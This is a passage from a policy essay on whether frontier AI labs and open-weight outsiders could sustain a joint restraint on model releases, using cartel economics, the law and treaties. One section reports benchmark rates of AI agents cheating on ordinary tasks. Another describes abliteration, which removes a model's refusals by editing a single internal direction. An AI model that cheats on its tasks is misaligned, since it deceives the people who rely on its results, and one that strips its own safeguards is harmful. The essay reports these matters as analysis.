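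Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. It commits developers to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), but it does not commit anyone to delay a model. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, while a Canadian list has six countries and ten companies (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

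A developer's signature, or lack of one, is weak evidence of whether it would break a joint restraint. Mistral has the lowest score in the index despite signing, and Google has the third highest without having signed. Meta's refusal in July 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more informative, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, which counts slightly against calling it a maverick.

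In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed a set of safety commitments. One of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The institute credits Z.ai with some arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. It attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China and criticizes them for deferring to the government. But if they do defer, an agreement with Beijing could bind all of them at once.

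Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent), did worse, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating rates show how well a developer controls its models but not whether it would delay one, so they matter here mainly as a reason not to treat all closed models as safer.

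### When Washington held back the leaders

Baker's second test requires a shock that affects one firm more than the others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request and launched the model publicly on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The July newsletter also covers new releases from xAI and Meta. By 17 July, Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3.

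The outsiders kept going when the government restrained Anthropic and OpenAI, but they did not immediately make the restricted capability available. The government was concerned about hacking, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at it than top US models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent. British and American government testers produced these results jointly in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the benchmarks they used measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

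This episode is only a partial test of Baker's theory, because the shock hit the leaders rather than a suspected maverick. A better test would be whether a sudden loss of chips at Moonshot or xAI changed how long the leading labs were willing to withhold models.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was the opposite kind of shock, because it suddenly made an outsider look stronger. Within three months, Google and OpenAI had both published frameworks with conditions about other developers' conduct. Anthropic's policy already had such a condition in October 2024, so the labs' concern about rivals predated R1, though the release may have prompted Google and OpenAI to add theirs.

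### Features that make a developer reluctant

A developer has less reason to hold back if it thinks the danger is small. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A developer that is behind also has more customers to win by releasing early, like the small firm in the three-firm example. A company that earns its money elsewhere can afford to give a model away. Amazon profits from cloud computing and Meta from advertising, though Google, a leading lab, has similar advantages.

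These features matter only if the developer can build what the others are withholding. Mistral's published models trail Moonshot's, so its scepticism probably would not shorten a restraint at the frontier. xAI and Meta are the best candidates for a maverick in Baker's sense, because they have huge data centres and have accepted only some of the leading labs' promises. Amazon has the right features, but its first strong open-weight model came out only in December 2026, too recently to show a pattern of conduct. The Chinese developers look more like a fringe or a group of entrants. Their releases limit how long a capability stays scarce, whether or not any one of them could be persuaded to wait.

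Several open-weight developers have also kept some of their best models closed. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, and Mistral kept those of Mistral Medium 3 private. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. The motive may have been money rather than caution, but a developer that keeps its weights is easier to bind to a joint restraint because it can still withdraw a model or add safeguards after release.

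### A leading lab might give way first

So far, the leading labs have backed away from their pledges more visibly than the outsiders have, partly because they had promised more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

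Fruits would not be surprised if an AI developer broke a joint restraint, since every player in a standard prisoner's dilemma has a reason to do so. The vitamin C cartel suggests telling the labs apart by their costs, because Roche, the member with the lowest costs, lost interest once outsiders had made cooperation less profitable for it than competition.

Suppose two leading labs each withhold a strong new model and earn 50 a month from older ones. A lab that releases first earns 70 for one month. If both then release, the stronger lab earns 45 a month and the weaker one 35, after accident costs. Open-weight models then take some of the profit from the older models but cannot yet match the new ones.

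| Monthly profit lost to open-weight models | Profit while holding back | Discount factor the stronger lab needs | Discount factor the weaker lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 46 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 44 | None is high enough | 0.74 |

If both labs have a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the stronger lab breaks the restraint once open-weight models take 4 a month. An observer might instead blame the weaker lab, which has less to offer customers and may complain more. In practice, either lab could be the first to break the restraint, since nobody outside the labs knows their actual profits. The pressure to break it would ease once outsiders could match the labs' new models, because releasing those models would then be worth less.

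Outsiders cannot publish a capability they have not reached, so a restraint shorter than their lag behind the leading labs can fail only if a leading lab breaks it. A restraint meant to last several years would have to survive both the leading labs' temptation to break it and outsiders catching up.

### How AI restraint differs from a price cartel

A cartel member that cuts its price can raise it again, and coordination sometimes recovers after a price war. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later restore the restraint on that capability, because other people keep copies. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call has the same limit, since keeping it would not remove the copies other people hold.

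Published weights are also not subject to the capacity limits that make a fringe tolerable, because anyone who has or can rent enough computing power can run them. An outsider faces limits earlier, when it has to find the chips, researchers and money to train the model.

A price war is also less useful as retaliation. If it costs an outsider nothing, the outsider's profit under punishment (N) equals its profit while cooperating (C), and its threshold, (D − C)/(D − N), is one. The threat then wouldn't deter any outsider that values later profits even slightly less than present ones. This applies to a company that gives away a model to sell something else, but less to Moonshot and Z.ai, because both charge for access to their models.

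The leading labs could instead retaliate by releasing the models they had withheld. But if they believed those models were dangerous, carrying out the threat would mean harming themselves and everyone else, so an outsider might reasonably expect them not to do it. A price war, by contrast, costs a cartel money but benefits its customers through lower prices.

### Limiting outsiders' chips

Export controls restrict an outsider's ability to train a model but don't change its willingness to release one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

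The export controls have not stopped Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which complied with the controls until the rules tightened in 2023. Later models have come within months of the leading labs' public ones. Even so, the lag might have been shorter without the controls.

Washington has also weighed other interests against slowing Chinese AI. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Controls on exports to China do not limit the chips that Amazon, Meta or xAI can buy at home. They may also make Beijing less willing to join an agreement, though a shortage of chips could equally give it more reason to bargain.

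### Laws that cover every large developer

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a government can restrain a closed model very quickly when the developer is within its reach. An order to restrain an open-weight model has to come before its release. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

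A law that applies to all developers could relieve each of the worry that its rivals will go ahead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

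A threshold based on training compute can miss efficient outsiders. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows about the model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

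Both laws mostly require developers to plan, test and report, and neither requires them to stop at a particular capability. The laws could make a joint restraint easier to monitor, but a developer could comply with both and still release the model that the others were withholding.

Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they had taken reasonable care. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to its developer and has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A developer that could pay in full would face an expected cost of $200 million and hold the model back, but one with only $1 billion in assets would face $10 million and release it. Courts would also find it hard to collect from a foreign developer, so liability might restrain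 the leading labs more than the outsiders.

### Agreements between countries

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all conditionally endorsed the option of a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. None of the three offered to pause first, and none specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

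Those conditions address the problem of followers directly, but they let the most reluctant country or company prevent any pause. A narrower agreement might do better. If only a few developers could reach a capability within a year, a one-year pause would need only their consent, and the parties could invite others as they caught up.

Some promises would be easier to verify than others. Inspectors can count chips and look for very large data centres, but a company can change its training methods without outsiders seeing it. A treaty that limited large training runs would therefore be easier to enforce than one that banned certain research. But it would become less reliable if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

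The Paris Call is much weaker than either kind of agreement. It offers common evaluations and an exchange of warnings, which countries would probably need before they could agree on a pause. But the United States and China, the governments with the most power over these developers, are not part of it.

### The antitrust risk in a safety agreement

The leading labs could try to bind one another by contract, but competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield identified 14 ways AI companies might cooperate for safety and examined them under EU competition law. They warned that some could be illegal if the companies designed them carelessly, and suggested ways to reduce the risk.

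American courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety is hard to use as a defence under that rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public.

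In September 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had said they wanted to slow development, and that American competition specialists feared this might amount to an illegal agreement. Two days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four developers had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit would put xAI (also called SpaceXAI) inside the coordinating group, although its safety record makes it look like an outsider. Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the developers kept releasing models.

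AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable because companies that slow down together gain from keeping others out. But a lab sincere about safety would need the same legal protection, so the motive can't be inferred from the request alone.

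Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One suggested that the Department of Justice promptly answer companies that ask in advance how it would treat a plan. The same expert noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully trade competition for safety, given the engineers' case. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not name them in its summary, so their answers show the range of arguments better than the balance of professional opinion.

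In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that the labs already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods or warnings about an attack is fairly easy to defend, because the labs can still compete on what they release and when. An agreement to delay models is much riskier. Official guidance would reduce the risk of prosecution, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

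An exemption would let Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to wait, but it would not oblige Meta or Moonshot to do so. If the labs tried to enforce the delay by denying chips or cloud services to open-weight developers, they would be jointly excluding rivals. A law that covered every large developer would avoid both problems, because companies can lawfully ask for regulation and then obey it. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to control the risks themselves.

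### When breaking a restraint would be a gain

Supporters of open weights see outsiders as a safeguard rather than a problem, because a restraint agreed by a few labs would leave those labs, and whichever government oversees them, in sole control of the most capable systems. A lab could keep using a model internally while telling others it was too dangerous. Customers and the public could not tell whether the lab was being cautious or protecting its sales.

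Outside checks on the leading labs are weak, which strengthens this argument. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI, the only developer to disclose how its external testing relates to internal use, said outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, and study how it works as well as what it produces.

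*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models and found a single pattern in each model's internal activity that largely controlled whether it refused a harmful request. The finding helped researchers understand how safety training works and why it is fragile. It also gave anyone with the weights a cheap way to remove a model's refusals, known as abliteration. The Paris Call names abliteration as a risk but also calls for preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety.

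*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open weights by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It found that existing research could not establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Its evidence predates models that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves, so it is a poor guide to the risks in late 2026, but the standard still applies. Supporters of a restraint have to show that the withheld model would add serious harm and that somebody will use the delay to reduce that harm.

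Supporters of an early release have a different burden. They would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers from immediate access, or that waiting does lasting damage, for example by letting a few companies entrench their power. This is because many of the benefits of open weights would survive a short delay. Researchers can study a model six months later, and a small company can still build on it, but nobody can undo an attack that the earlier release made possible.

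The balance depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. Suppose public access to a model is worth 10 a month, and early release risks a harm of 2,000 that work during the delay could prevent. A six-month delay loses 60 and is worthwhile if it has more than a 3 percent chance of preventing the harm. A two-year delay loses 240 and needs more than a 12 percent chance. If the labs' power also becomes harder to challenge the longer only they have the model, the loss from each further month rises, and the case for an outsider that ends the restraint grows stronger.
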